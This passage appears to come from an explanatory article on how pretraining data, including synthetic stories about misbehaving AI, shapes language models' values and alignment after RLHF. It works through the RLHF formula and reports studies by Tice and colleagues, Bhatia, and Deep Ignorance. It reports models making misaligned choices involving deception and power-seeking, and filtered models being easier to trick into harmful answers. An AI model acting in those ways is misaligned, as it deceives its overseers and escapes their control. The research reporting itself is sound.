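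The Chinese corpus is small. A Chinese character normally takes up three bytes, so 120 gigabytes of plain text would hold about 40 billion characters, less than 1 percent of the number of tokens in Olmo 3's main training run. A small share can still matter, since Tice and colleagues' synthetic documents had an effect at only about 1 percent of the data. But those documents dealt directly with the situations in the test, while a general corpus covers everything from cooking to law. No one seems to have published a comparison of models trained with and without the Chinese corpus, so its effect on a model's opinions is unknown.

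### Pretraining or post-training

Researchers disagree about how much pretraining still affects a model's behavior after post-training. Some think pretraining gives a model tendencies that post-training only covers up. Others think post-training determines how the finished model behaves, and that the web pages supply mostly knowledge and language.

The mathematics of RLHF leaves room for both. If training reaches the maximum of the formula that balances reward against staying close to the earlier model, the probability of an answer is proportional to

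*π*₀(*y*|*x*) × exp( *r*(*x*, *y*) / *β* )

The first factor is the probability before RLHF, and the second depends on the reward. Suppose a model is four times as likely to answer "Love" as "Freedom", and the reward model scores "Freedom" 0.1 higher. With *β* at 0.1, "Love" is still about 1.5 times as likely, but with *β* at 0.02, "Freedom" becomes 37 times as likely. If the reward model scores both answers equally, the original preference does not change. Christian and colleagues showed that the reward itself can carry a preference from pretraining, so the base model can influence both factors.

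Tice and colleagues' post-training results support the first view, since a 25-point gap remained after the models received identical training. However, the safety examples in that training dealt mostly with toxic language and dangerous requests, not with deception or power-seeking. Post-training aimed at the tested behavior might have narrowed the gap further.

A 2025 study led by Mehar Bhatia supports the second view. It tracked the values that Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models expressed during post-training. Training on example answers mostly set these values, and the later preference stage rarely changed them. One likely reason is that the better and worse answers in common preference datasets express much the same values. The study started with pretrained models, so it can't show what effect different pretraining data would have had.

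Both sets of results fit a simpler account, in which post-training changes the tendencies its examples and rewards cover and leaves others mostly unchanged. Training a model heavily on refusals will make it refuse, but may not change its preference for freedom over love.

The experiment with posts from 4chan suggested that bad pretraining text can even make later correction easier, and Tice and colleagues saw something similar. Their model trained on extra stories about bad AI made the most misaligned choices before post-training, but afterwards it made fewer than the model trained on ordinary data. They suggest that a model may need some idea of bad behavior before training can steer it away. Their helpful documents often described an AI that considered the wrong action and rejected it.

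*Deep Ignorance* cites two studies in which models trained on filtered text and then given safety training were sometimes easier to trick into harmful answers than models trained on unfiltered text. It also retested models from one of the studies and found that filtering did not consistently make them harder to retrain for harmful purposes. These results fit the paper's suggestion that filtering works better against precise facts than against general tendencies, but nobody has tested that distinction directly, and the models in the two studies had fewer than two billion parameters.

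It is hard to predict from these experiments what would happen in a leading chatbot. Its developers use much more post-training than Tice and colleagues did, including long reinforcement learning and written principles, and this should weaken the influence of pretraining. But Tice and colleagues cite research in which models tended to drift back towards their pretrained behavior when trained further, and this tendency was stronger with larger models and more pretraining data.
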